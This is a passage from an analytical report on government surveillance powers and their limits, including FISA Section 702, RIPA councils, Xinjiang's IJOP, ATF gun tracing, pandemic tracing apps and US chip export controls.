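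The bureau changed that default in 2021 and began requiring lawyers to approve large batches of searches. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), an official fact sheet, reports 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. In April 2024 Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which made many of the FBI's own changes compulsory. More than half of the fall between 2022 and 2024 had happened by the end of 2023, so the law cannot be its only cause. Pressure from the court and the prospect of losing Section 702 had probably made the FBI more careful.

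These figures count separate search terms, so one person with a passport and three e-mail addresses can account for four. They can also be too high because if an agent runs 50 searches as a batch and one concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50. But Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, testified to Congress that the FBI failed to track all its searches and that the true number may be much higher. In 2025, the Justice Department's inspector general had described one such gap, a filter that let agents pull up a particular person's messages without logging a search.

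The fact sheet reports 98.9 per cent compliance with the rules. If that rate held for all 7,413 searches in 2025, about 80 broke the rules. The Justice Department audits every search but also oversees the FBI, so the figure is not independent. However, the department's auditors had uncovered many of the earlier violations.

### What Congress changed in 2024

The 2024 law requires agents to write down a reason for each search for an American and get a supervisor or lawyer to approve the search. It also bans searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, except in emergencies or when prosecutors must find evidence to give to the defence. In *One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702*, Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, counts more than 50 reforms in the law.

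The same law widened the power by adding international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence. In February 2025 the surveillance court rejected the government's first certificate for drug-related surveillance because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not spell out the stricter test that applies to information about Americans. The court approved an amended version in April. The law also extended the duty to help with surveillance to any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, apart from places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. Goitein described those covered as "a dizzying range of U.S. companies and organizations". The Justice Department promised to use the new definition narrowly, but the law does not require it to.

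Extending Section 702 to drugs moved it further from the dangers that had justified it. But Congress made this change in a public vote, and a court then made the government correct its rules before the collection began. The phone-records programme, by contrast, had grown through a secret interpretation of one word.

### Its value and the argument over warrants

The intelligence agencies have much better evidence for Section 702 than they had for the phone records. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (Michigan Public, 2026). According to the FBI's fact sheet, it provides 77 per cent of the bureau's technical reporting on Russia and 53 per cent on China. These shares measure how much the agencies use the data, not how much harm it prevents. But the oversight board that found almost no value in the phone records studied Section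 702 later in 2014 and found about 30 cases in which Section 702 data had first revealed an unknown terrorist or plot.

Little of this evidence concerns searches for Americans. The NSA found Zazi by reading a foreign target's email, without needing to search for his name. In 2023 the board's majority wrote that it had received little justification for the nearly five million searches for Americans the FBI made from 2019 to 2022. Officials answer that such searches can help them warn victims of foreign hackers. The FBI made 786 of its 2025 searches mainly to protect the person it searched for.

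Privacy groups want agents to get a warrant before they search the database for Americans' messages. *Section 702*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Constitution does not require one, because the government already holds the messages lawfully. It compares the search to FBI agents reading a suspect's tax returns, which the tax office already has. The analogy is weak, because taxpayers send their returns to the government, whereas the Americans in the database were writing to somebody else. The government could collect their messages without a warrant only because it was not targeting them.

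The surveillance court has ruled four times that the government does not need a warrant to search for an American's communications. In February 2025, however, a federal trial judge ruled that it does, unless an established exception applies. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* notes that no court had reached that conclusion before and that the case is on appeal. In Congress, a proposal to require warrants failed in the House of Representatives in April 2024 by a vote of 212 to 212.

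### The lapse of June 2026

The 2024 law renewed Section 702 for only two years. In April 2026 Republican leaders tried to extend it for five years and then for 18 months, as President Trump wanted, but both attempts failed (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days*, 2026). Congress passed a stopgap to 30 April and then another of 45 days, which passed the House by 261 votes to 111, according to Michigan Public. On 11 June the House voted 218 to 198 against another extension, to 2 July (McCarthy and Hill, *Spy law on track to lapse after Congress rejects extension*, 2026). Section 702 expired the next day for the first time since 2008.

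Sources disagree about why Congress missed the deadline to extend Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026) traces the breakdown of talks to one of Trump's appointments. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* attributes the failure to Republican leaders' refusal to allow votes on reforms.

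The surveillance continued after the lapse. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders stay in force until they expire, and lawmakers say the court had approved another year of collection in March. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In June two senior Republican senators asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to fill the gap. Under such an order, the surveillance would again rest on presidential authority, as the phone-records programme did before 2006.

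In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill before the arrival of the new Democratic majority, which would probably insist on reforms. More than 25 civil-society groups objected to adding it without a proper debate. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) notes that by 18 November negotiators had not decided whether the bill would include it. The sunset clause had given opponents a real chance to demand changes, though the agencies lost nothing at first because of the court's one-year approval.

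### British councils and the magistrates

Parliament named local councils in the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA) and allowed covert surveillance to prevent or detect any crime. Councils had already been secretly watching suspected benefit cheats and rogue traders for years, with no specific law governing the practice. The Human Rights Act, which took effect in October 2000, required a clear legal basis for such intrusions, and RIPA supplied one. A council manager could authorise staff to follow and film people in public without approval from anyone outside the council. Yet British newspapers often called RIPA an anti-terrorism law, and were shocked when councils used it to catch people whose dogs fouled the pavement.

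In 2008 Poole Borough Council used the power on Jenny Paton, her partner and their three children. Officials wrongly suspected that the family had lied about living in a school's catchment area, and for about three weeks they followed the children and noted the family's movements. In 2010 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that is now hearing Apple's case, ruled that the surveillance was unlawful because it was neither necessary nor proportionate. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, asked councils for their records and counted 8,575 authorisations by 372 councils in the two years to March 2010, or about one a month per council. Many concerned fraud or the sale of alcohol to children, but others concerned littering and noisy neighbours.

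Since November 2012, councils in England and Wales have needed a magistrate's approval before carrying out surveillance. Public bodies outside law enforcement, including councils and the benefits department, authorised nearly 9,900 operations in 2008–09 and about 4,400 in 2013–14, the first full year under the new rule, according to the official surveillance commissioner. By the end of the decade, councils themselves were carrying out only a few hundred a year.

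The magistrates may not account for the whole fall, because the total had already dropped by 14 per cent, to about 8,500, in 2009–10. If it had kept falling at that rate, it would have reached about 4,600 by 2013–14 anyway. Two years are too few to establish a trend, and benefits inspectors did not need a magistrate, so this calculation cannot show that the rule had no effect. But it does show that comparing the years before and after 2012 provides only weak evidence of an effect.

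Bad publicity and the Poole ruling had also made councils wary, and after 2010 the government cut their budgets heavily. From 2014 the benefits department took over most of their fraud investigations. Some surveillance may have continued without appearing in the totals, because RIPA protects councils that follow its procedure but does not make it a crime to watch people without following it.

The main complication is that ministers introduced another rule on the same day as the magistrates' check. Councils may now use covert surveillance only to investigate crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison, or the sale of alcohol or tobacco to children. This rule alone ended its authorised use against dog fouling and littering. The American figures suggest this limit mattered more than the magistrates' check. Secret searches under the Patriot Act have always needed a judge's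 approval, but the law allows them for any federal crime, and their number has kept rising.

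## Gun records, controlled goods in Xinjiang and infection-tracing apps

The magistrates' check and the six-month rule limited how British councils could use a power they already had. A government can also limit itself earlier, by choosing what data to gather, who keeps it and how easily anyone can search it. Countries with similar aims have chosen very differently, both in controlling dangerous everyday goods and in tracing infections.

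### Knives and fuel in Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in north-western China, is the home of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people. In June 2015 a knife and bomb attack on a police checkpoint in the city of Kashgar killed at least 18 people, according to Radio Free Asia's *Authorities in Xinjiang Require Special Permits to Buy Kitchen Knives*. That August the city's police began requiring a permit to buy a kitchen knife. Applicants had to give their name, ethnicity, address and ID number, and say how many knives they wanted and where they would buy them.

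In July 2016, petrol stations in Xinjiang began making drivers swipe their ID cards before filling up. In January 2017, a town in Aksu prefecture gave residents three days to have their names and ID numbers engraved on every blade they owned, including fruit knives and sickles (Hong Kong Free Press, *Xinjiang town orders residents to engrave names, ID numbers on knives*, 2017).

Rules like these can have a reasonable purpose. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2018) quotes a police researcher who worked on a data system in a county near Kashgar as saying that if someone who usually bought 5 kilos of fertiliser suddenly bought 15, officers would visit to check its use and lower the alert if they found no problem. Fertiliser can be used to make bombs, and the European Union also makes shops report suspicious purchases of explosive ingredients. But European shops report only those purchases, whereas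 the Chinese system searched fuel, vehicle and other data about people's daily lives for anything suspicious.

From 2016 the Xinjiang police also set up the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a much larger system covering the whole region. It combines data from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations and electricity meters with officials' notes from home visits. The state-owned military contractor that built it had announced a project to predict terrorism from people's everyday behaviour. Chinese police need no court order for this kind of surveillance.

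### What the police app looked for

Officials use a phone app to send information to the platform and receive orders from it. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), the campaign group Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. They read the source code and recreated many of the screens. They had no password and never connected to the police servers, so they could see the app's instructions on what officers should look for, but not how often it flagged anyone or how the central system worked.

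The code listed 36 types of people for special attention. A few had an obvious link to violence, such as people who knew how to weld and make explosives. Others included people who had stopped using a smartphone, collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm", or seldom used their front door and did not socialise with neighbours. The app also treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many programs for getting round censorship.

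Much of the system seemed to follow simple rules. For example, it compared the person buying fuel with the registered owner of the car. If they differed, it sent an officer to find out why. The officer chose a reason such as "borrowed" or "rental" from a menu and noted whether the case needed further investigation. The app's code shows that the platform received data on fuel purchases. There is no similar evidence for knife purchases, although buyers had to show the same ID card.

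### What happened to the people it flagged

Some people could no longer travel. One man, whom police had released after several weeks in detention, set off an alarm when he entered a shopping centre. Officers told him to stay away from public places. He had received no notice of the restriction and had no way to appeal against it.

Officials held many others without charge or trial in "political education" camps. The Xinjiang Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), a leaked document, reports that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them (64 per cent) to "education and training" and placed 706 (3 per cent) in criminal detention. The Chinese government called the leaked papers "pure fabrication and fake news", according to the International Consortium of Investigative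 Journalists, which published them.

A second leak contained the reasons for individual detentions. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu. Uyghurs abroad identified 18 of them as close relatives. Officials had cited terrorism or extremism for about 10 per cent of the detainees on the list, but accused none of these people of committing or planning violence. The platform had flagged one woman for "links to sensitive countries" after she received four calls from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch rang the number and reached her sister.

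The Communist Party's campaign determined how many people went to the camps, and the platform supplied many of the names. An official told Human Rights Watch that officials at first arrested people who spread terrorist videos or took part in riots. After their superiors set quotas, they began arresting drunkards, people who argued in the neighbourhood and people they considered lazy. The platform produced more alerts than officials could check, so some asked leading questions and filled in harmless answers.

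Officials later reused the data for purposes unrelated to violence. They used it to vet applicants for police jobs and anti-poverty programmes, and to select politically reliable Uyghurs for transfer to factories elsewhere in China, often under coercive conditions.

The government says Xinjiang has had no terrorist attack since the end of 2016. Outsiders cannot check this, because the state tightly controls information about violence there. No one can separate the effect of the knife and fuel rules from the effect of detaining up to a million people. The surveillance has lasted well beyond the attacks that prompted it. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) uses government and company records to trace the same surveillance architecture in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong.

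### Tracing an American gun without a register

American police also want to know who bought a weapon they find at a crime scene. The Gun Control Act of 1968 makes licensed dealers record each sale, but they keep the records on their own premises. In 1978 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal gun laws, proposed that dealers send it quarterly sales reports. The reports would not have named buyers, but opponents saw them as a first step towards registering guns. Congress responded by forbidding the agency to spend money on centralising dealers' records.

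The Firearms Owners' Protection Act of 1986 went further. It bars the ATF from making any new rule that would move dealers' records to a government facility or create a register of guns, owners or sales. (Machine guns and a few other weapons have had a federal register since 1934.) GAO's *Firearms Data* (2016), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, explains how a trace works under these limits:

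1. Police send the gun's maker and serial number to the ATF's tracing centre in West Virginia.
2. The centre checks its own databases. One holds the reports that dealers must file when somebody buys two or more handguns within five business days.
3. If nothing matches, an analyst contacts the manufacturer, which names the wholesaler it sold the gun to. The wholesaler names the shop, and the shop looks up the buyer. Each business has 24 hours to reply. Some manufacturers and wholesalers let the analyst search a server at their own site instead, but only by exact serial number.
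4. If a business has closed, its records are already at the centre, because the law requires closed dealers to hand them over. The centre stores them as pictures that a computer cannot search for text. The analyst finds the right batch by the dealer's licence number and the date, then reads through it, sometimes for thousands of pages.

If a manufacturer, a wholesaler and a shop each take the full 24 hours, the replies alone take three days. The ATF usually completes urgent traces in about a day, but routine ones have often taken a week or more. In the year to September 2015 the centre completed 372,992 traces, and 36 per cent of them relied on records from closed businesses. Some closed dealers send their records as computer files, which the staff also convert into unsearchable images.

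About 68 per cent of traces identified a shop or a buyer. Some of the others would have failed even with a central register, because police sometimes describe the gun too poorly for anyone to trace it. Even a successful trace normally leads only to the first buyer, who may have sold the gun privately years earlier. The lack of a register also makes it harder for police to find out whether someone who has just lost the right to own guns still has any.

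### How well the limits held

After three members of Congress asked whether the ATF was obeying the spending ban, GAO examined four of the agency's 16 databases that contained buyers' details and found two breaches of the ban.

Starting in 2000, the ATF copied records from eight defunct manufacturers, importers and wholesalers onto a single server at its tracing centre. Analysts searched the server only by serial number, but the agency could have reconfigured it to search by any field, including buyers' details. The ATF deleted the records in March 2016, after the GAO objected.

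The other breach began in 2007, when inspectors near the Mexican border started listing used guns, mostly in pawnshops, of the kinds that drug cartels favoured. They recorded 11,693 guns but no buyers. The agency's lawyers, who had not seen the plan beforehand, stopped it in October 2009 because the guns had no link to a criminal investigation, but the data stayed in the tracing system for more than another six years.

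Both schemes broke a limit to serve an existing purpose, tracing guns faster. GAO also found lapses that put buyers' privacy at risk. ATF policy was to delete buyers' names from the multiple-sales database after two years unless police had traced the gun, but 10,041 names remained long after that. A software fault let any ATF agent with access to the tracing software print lists that could include buyers' names. The system kept no record of who printed them, so the agency could not rule out misuse.

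By late 2021 the ATF held about 920 million records from closed dealers, most of them as digital images. Gun-rights groups call this a de facto register. They have a point, because text-recognition software could probably make the images searchable fairly quickly. The inconvenient format protects gun owners only as long as the law and a powerful lobby that watches the agency closely prevent the ATF from making that change.

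### Red health codes in Henan

During the Covid-19 pandemic, people in China had to show a health code on their phones to enter shops, offices and stations. A green code let them in, while a red one generally meant quarantine. Government computers set the colour, and users could not see the data behind it.

In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings. Depositors planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, that June. Many found that their health codes had turned red, although they had tested negative and had not been near an outbreak. Some had never left home and had only scanned a Zhengzhou code that other depositors had shared online.

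The story caused outrage on Chinese social media, and even state media criticised the city. Within about two weeks, Zhengzhou's disciplinary commission confirmed that officials had given red codes to more than a thousand depositors without authority. It punished five officials and removed the most senior from his posts. National health officials said that no one may change a code for reasons unrelated to the epidemic. The depositors did protest in July. Men in plain clothes beat some of them, and the authorities then began repaying the smaller accounts.

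Officials had reused a quarantine system to stop people from complaining about a bank. The punishments show that even an authoritarian government may act against such drift when it embarrasses the leadership. But there were many depositors, and their grievance was not openly political. In November 2021 the human-rights lawyer Xie Yang said his health code had turned red as he prepared to visit the mother of a jailed citizen journalist, and no official is known to have been punished for that.

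### Singapore's promise

Singapore launched its TraceTogether app in March 2020. Phones that came near each other exchanged temporary codes by Bluetooth, and each phone logged the codes it received. A user who tested positive uploaded the log to the health ministry. The ministry had issued the codes and could match them to phone numbers, so its staff could call the users who had been near the patient.

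Ministers said that they would use the data only for contact tracing. By January 2021 almost four in five residents had joined, using either the app or a wearable token, and the government planned to make one of the two compulsory for entering many public places. That month a minister told Parliament that the police could obtain the data under the criminal procedure code, which lets them demand almost any information they need for an investigation. The police had already done so in a murder case. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister who had given the assurance, said he had not been thinking of the code when he spoke.

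In February Parliament passed a law restricting police use of tracing data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. Officials who misused the data could go to prison for up to two years. The law gave police much narrower access than the criminal procedure code did, but it permitted uses that the original promise had ruled out. The government ended the programme in 2023 and deleted the data, except for some kept for the murder case.

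Singapore's government may not have meant to deceive anyone. A minister's promise that officials won't use data in a certain way does not override an existing general police power. Anyone drafting such a promise would have had to check every law that lets an official demand information.

### How the Apple and Google design worked

In April 2020 Apple and Google announced a tracing system for the phones they supply with software, which together means nearly every smartphone. Health authorities in dozens of countries and American states built apps on it. It worked as follows:

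1. Each phone created a new random key every day. From that key it calculated 144 short codes, one for every ten minutes, and broadcast them by Bluetooth.
2. Nearby phones stored the codes they received for 14 days. The codes looked random, so nobody could link them to a person or to one another without the key.
3. A user who tested positive could choose to upload the past 14 daily keys to a health authority's server. The log of other people's codes stayed on the phone.
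4. Every other phone regularly downloaded the published keys, recalculated up to 14 × 144 = 2,016 codes for each infected user, and compared them with its own log. If enough of them matched, it warned its owner.

The app's server held random keys from infected people but no record of whom they had met, so the police had no central list of contacts to seize. Officials also could not turn a person's status red, because each phone calculated its own warning and showed it only to its owner. Proposals for privacy-preserving checks on AI chips likewise aim to avoid creating a central record that could be seized.

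Health officials could not see who had received a warning, so they could not ring those people, check that they stayed at home or offer them help. They also could not use the system to find out whether infections were spreading in bars or offices, because Apple and Google banned apps that used it from collecting location data. Anyone who received a warning could ignore it.

Britain wanted more information, so it first built an app that uploaded contacts to a central database. Apple restricted how apps could use Bluetooth in the background, and in trials the British app detected only 4 per cent of nearby iPhones. The government switched to the Apple and Google system in June 2020. In 2021 the companies also blocked an update that would have let infected users upload a list of places they had visited. Two unelected companies had overruled a health ministry, though this protected citizens' privacy.

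The decentralised app still helped to control the disease. Researchers estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that it had prevented about 280,000 to 590,000 infections in England and Wales in its first three months. The range is wide because they used two methods of estimation, and the study could not show whether a centralised app would have done better. The design was not perfectly private. In 2021 the privacy firm AppCensus found that Android phones wrote the codes to a system log that some preinstalled apps could read. Google then fixed the fault.

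### Promises, statutes and designs under different governments

Germany used two kinds of tracing system at once, so it offers a fairer test of safeguards than comparing China with Singapore or the United States. That comparison cannot separate the effect of a safeguard from that of the political system. Germany's official warning app used the Apple and Google design. Many bars and restaurants also used Luca, a private app that recorded customers' names and visits in encrypted form. The health office and the venue had to act together to decrypt the records, and federal law banned using them for anything except tracing infections.

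In November 2021 a man died after a fall outside a pub in Mainz. Police looking for witnesses persuaded the local health office to request the pub's guest list as if there had been an infection, then used it to contact 21 people. Prosecutors later admitted they had no legal basis for this and apologised. The statute gave people grounds to object afterwards, but the design of the official app would have prevented the police from getting a guest list from it.

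Statutes nonetheless achieved more in Germany, Singapore and the United States than written rules did in China. American gun owners had members of Congress who demanded an audit, and Germans had newspapers that could expose the police. China's 2021 personal data law applies to state bodies but did not stop officials in Zhengzhou. Nobody in Xinjiang can hold the authorities to account, which Human Rights Watch blames on the lack of independent courts and a free press.

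A good technical design is harder for a single police officer or health official to get round, but a government has to accept it first. Britain accepted one because its own app worked badly on iPhones, and German ministers switched to the decentralised design after privacy experts protested. The Chinese government wanted to control people's movements, so a system that told only the phone's owner about a risk would have been useless for that.

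## Export controls on chips and the policing of scientists

Exporters have had much less protection than American gun owners, who had a statute limiting what the ATF could do and a lobby that watched the agency closely. For most of the 24 years before August 2018, US controls on dual-use goods rested on emergency powers because the export statute had lapsed. The law that Congress then passed gives judges little to enforce.

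### Twenty-three years of emergency

In 1949 Congress created a general system of peacetime export controls, which it renewed for a few years at a time. The last of these temporary laws was the Export Administration Act of 1979. When it lapsed, presidents turned to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets a president regulate almost any foreign transaction after declaring a national emergency.

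Such an emergency is supposed to concern an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. President Clinton wrote in his *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report on the National Emergency* (The American Presidency Project) that he had declared one in August 1994 to deal with the threat "caused by the lapse of the Export Administration Act", which Congress had not renewed. A declaration lasts only a year unless the president renews it. President Bush gave the same reason for a renewal in 2002 (*Continuation of Emergency Regarding Export Control Regulations*, Federal Register), and so did President Trump in 2017 (*Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations*, JURIST).

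The first long stretch ran from August 1994 to November 2000, or six years and three months. Congress then revived the old Act for nine months. The second stretch ran from August 2001 to August 2018, four days short of 17 years. The two stretches total just over 23 years. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) gives "nearly 24 years", a figure that includes the nine months between them.

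Presidents did not engineer this entrenchment. The Clinton administration had proposed a new law in February 1994, before the old one lapsed. *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization* (Fergusson, Shuey and colleagues, 2003) describes a Congress split between members who wanted to promote exports and members who worried about national security. The Senate passed a replacement by 85 votes to 14 in September 2001, but the House and Senate never agreed on one. Many reformers on both sides disliked the emergency system because it left the controls open to legal challenge. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2019), some scholars think emergency powers let presidents act without checks, while others see them as a quick way to do what Congress wants. The export controls fit the second view better, since nobody in Congress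 seriously proposed letting them end.

The national emergency over export controls has continued even though its original reason no longer applies. A few old sanctions provisions still depend on IEEPA, according to the notice quoted in Visual Compliance's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2021), so presidents keep renewing the emergency. As of August 2026, it had been in effect for 25 years.

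### What Congress made permanent in 2018

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 restored the statutory basis for export controls and, unlike its predecessors, has no expiry date. Congress therefore gave up the regular chance to demand changes that it had kept for Section 702.

The Act limits the use of export controls. According to U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), the government may use them "only to the extent necessary" to restrict items that would help another country's military in ways that harm American security, to significantly further foreign policy, or to meet international obligations. But the foreign policy ground can cover almost anything. The Act also authorises is-informed letters to single firms and lets the Commerce Department take "any other action as is necessary" that no law forbids. The department used its export powers again in June 2026 for the order against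 Anthropic's models.

Courts can do little to police these limits. Most federal agencies must consult the public before they make a rule, and a court can strike the rule down if it is arbitrary. The U.S. Code exempts nearly all export-control decisions from both public consultation and this kind of review. The exclusion of ordinary judicial review was not new in 2018, since the National Academies noted it in the 1979 Act. A company can still argue that the department has violated the Constitution or a clear command in the statute. Changji Esquel, a textile firm in Xinjiang, made the statutory argument after the department restricted exports to it in 2020 over alleged forced labour. It said that the Act did not allow restrictions on human-rights grounds. In 2022 a federal appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, found that the firm was unlikely to succeed. The Act's text supports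 this finding, because it lists the protection of human rights among the aims of foreign policy.

Other rules extend the controls beyond the published list of goods. The catch-all rules, which date from the early 1990s, require a licence for any item if the exporter knows that it will help someone make missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by choosing not to find out. Related rules cover what Americans do anywhere in the world, even when they work only with foreign goods.

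The foreign direct product rule lets the United States require a licence for goods made abroad using American technology. A factory in Taiwan can make a chip to a Chinese design without American parts, but it will almost certainly use American machines and design software, so the rule can cover the chip. This makes the toolmakers a chokepoint, a place in the supply chain where whoever has control can cut others off. In 2020 the Commerce Department applied a version of the rule to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and Taiwan's TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips, stopped taking Huawei's orders. A 2022 version covers other listed Chinese companies, including the AI chip firm Cambricon.

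The system is usually much milder than its legal reach suggests. Fergusson, Kerr and Casey report that about 97 per cent of US trade by value was subject to the rules in 2019, but only 0.4 per cent of exports needed a licence. The department denied just over 1 per cent of nearly 33,000 applications. But the rules affect some people more than others. About 44 per cent of the deemed-export licences the department reviewed that year were for Chinese nationals in the United States.

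### The China Initiative

In November 2018 Jeff Sessions, then attorney general, launched the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage and trade-secret theft for China's benefit. One of its goals was to deal with "non-traditional collectors", the department's term for people such as university researchers whom China had recruited to pass on technology.

The Justice Department never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so in December 2021 *MIT Technology Review* compiled its own list from court records and the department's announcements. It found 77 cases with 148 defendants. Only 19 cases (25 per cent) included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets. Another 23 (30 per cent) concerned what the magazine called research integrity. In most of these, prosecutors accused scientists of hiding Chinese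 jobs or money when they applied for American grants. About a quarter of all the defendants had been convicted, though many of the others were awaiting trial or were in China, beyond the reach of American courts.

Funding agencies ask applicants about other jobs and grants mainly to detect conflicts of interest and avoid paying twice for the same work. In the grant cases, prosecutors reused the answers in a campaign against spying, usually without alleging that the scientist had given China any secret. A false statement on a federal form is still a crime, and a hidden contract with a Chinese university may be a reason to investigate further. But universities had long encouraged partnerships with Chinese institutions, and the disclosure rules were often unclear.

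The case of Gang Chen shows how badly this could go wrong. Chen, a naturalised American, is a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how heat moves through materials. FBI agents arrested him at home in January 2021. Prosecutors accused him of concealing several Chinese positions from the Energy Department, which funded his research, and of failing to report a foreign bank account. The US attorney in Boston said publicly that the case was "not just about greed, but about loyalty to China". Prosecutors also cited about $19 million from a university in Shenzhen, but MIT said the money was for a partnership with the institute, not for Chen himself.

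The main charge against Chen depended on what the Energy Department had asked him to disclose. Its officials later told prosecutors that the form had not required him to list the positions, and that the positions would not have affected the grant. Investigators could have asked the department about this before they charged him. The government dropped every charge in January 2022, a year after the arrest. Chen went back to work but said he was now afraid to apply for federal money.

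Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee was the first academic to stand trial under the programme. FBI agents had watched him and his son for nearly two years and found no spying, so prosecutors charged him with hiding a Chinese post from NASA. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him. Other prosecutions succeeded. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme. Another jury heard exactly the sort of case that Sessions had described and convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer extradited from Belgium, of trying to steal jet-engine technology from GE Aviation. He was sentenced to 20 years in prison.

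Of the 148 defendants on the magazine's list, 130 (88 per cent) were of Chinese heritage. That figure alone does not prove bias, because Chinese agencies recruit heavily among people with family or professional ties to China, and the list includes hackers who live there. A better test would compare scientists with ties to China to scientists with ties to, say, France who left similar things off their forms, but a programme that looked only for links to China could not provide the data for it.

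Surveys give some idea of the effect on scientists who were never charged. In 2021 the Committee of 100, a Chinese-American organisation, and the University of Arizona surveyed nearly 2,000 scientists at 83 universities. About 51 per cent of those of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety about surveillance by the US government, compared with 12 per cent of the others. A second survey, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023, covered 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. An advocacy group, the Asian American Scholar Forum, distributed the second survey, and frightened people may have been more likely to respond. The first survey is harder to dismiss because it had a comparison group.

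In January 2022 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said the bureau had more than 2,000 open investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information or technology. The following month Matthew Olsen, head of the Justice Department's national security division, ended the programme after a three-month review. He said he had found no sign of racial bias and that genuine concern about national security had driven the prosecutors. But he said that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China, and he acknowledged the chilling effect on science. The department moved to a strategy that covers several hostile states and promised to handle more grant cases with civil or administrative penalties.

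The courts checked the government much more effectively in these prosecutions than they do in export licensing. Prosecutors had to prove each charge in public, and their cases failed when they could not. Even so, Hu lost his job for more than a year and Chen spent a year under indictment.

### From a ban on chips to a share of the revenue

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and it normally refused applications. It said it was concerned that China would use the chips for weapons, military planning and surveillance. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with slower ones that fell just below the limits. The department tightened the limits in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply.

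In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 too. That August it let Nvidia and its rival AMD resume selling such chips to China, and the companies agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the much more powerful H200 if the government received a 25 per cent share.

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia when it made these deals, described the bargaining to members of Congress on 1 December 2026, according to a transcript quoted by Cameron (2026) in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. Huang said that Trump first demanded 50 per cent of the sales, Huang suggested 15, and Trump settled on 25. Huang called the chance to compete in China "a big gift for us".

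Charging Nvidia for the H20 licence was leverage, because a payment to the US Treasury does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese army. The government should have refused the licence if the chip was dangerous and granted it without charge if it was safe. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said, "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips." Some conditions on the H200 did address security. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and that a company could send China no more than half as many as it sold at home.

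The payments also raised a legal problem. The Constitution forbids any tax or duty on exports, and the 2018 Act forbids any fee for processing or considering a licence application. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because exporters paid according to the value of their cargo rather than their use of the harbour. The payments have the same defect because they are a percentage of sales.

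When reporters asked about this in August 2025, the White House press secretary said the Commerce Department was still working out the legality. Officials defended the policy itself more confidently, saying that the H20 was an old chip, that Chinese developers who bought American hardware would keep depending on it, and that taxpayers deserved a share of the proceeds.

The administration found a different legal route for the H200. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia could ship them to the United States before sending them on to China, and the government could collect its 25 per cent as a tariff when they arrived (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). The Constitution allows tariffs on imports. The laboratory test also provided a reason to route the chips through the United States. But the tariff exempted most chips meant for use in the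 United States, so it fell mainly on those that were leaving again, and a court might well treat it as an export tax in disguise. Huang made the tariff harder to defend when he described the payment as a licensing fee for inspecting the technology (BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026)). The Act bans licensing fees, and a quarter of a chip's price is more than an inspection costs.

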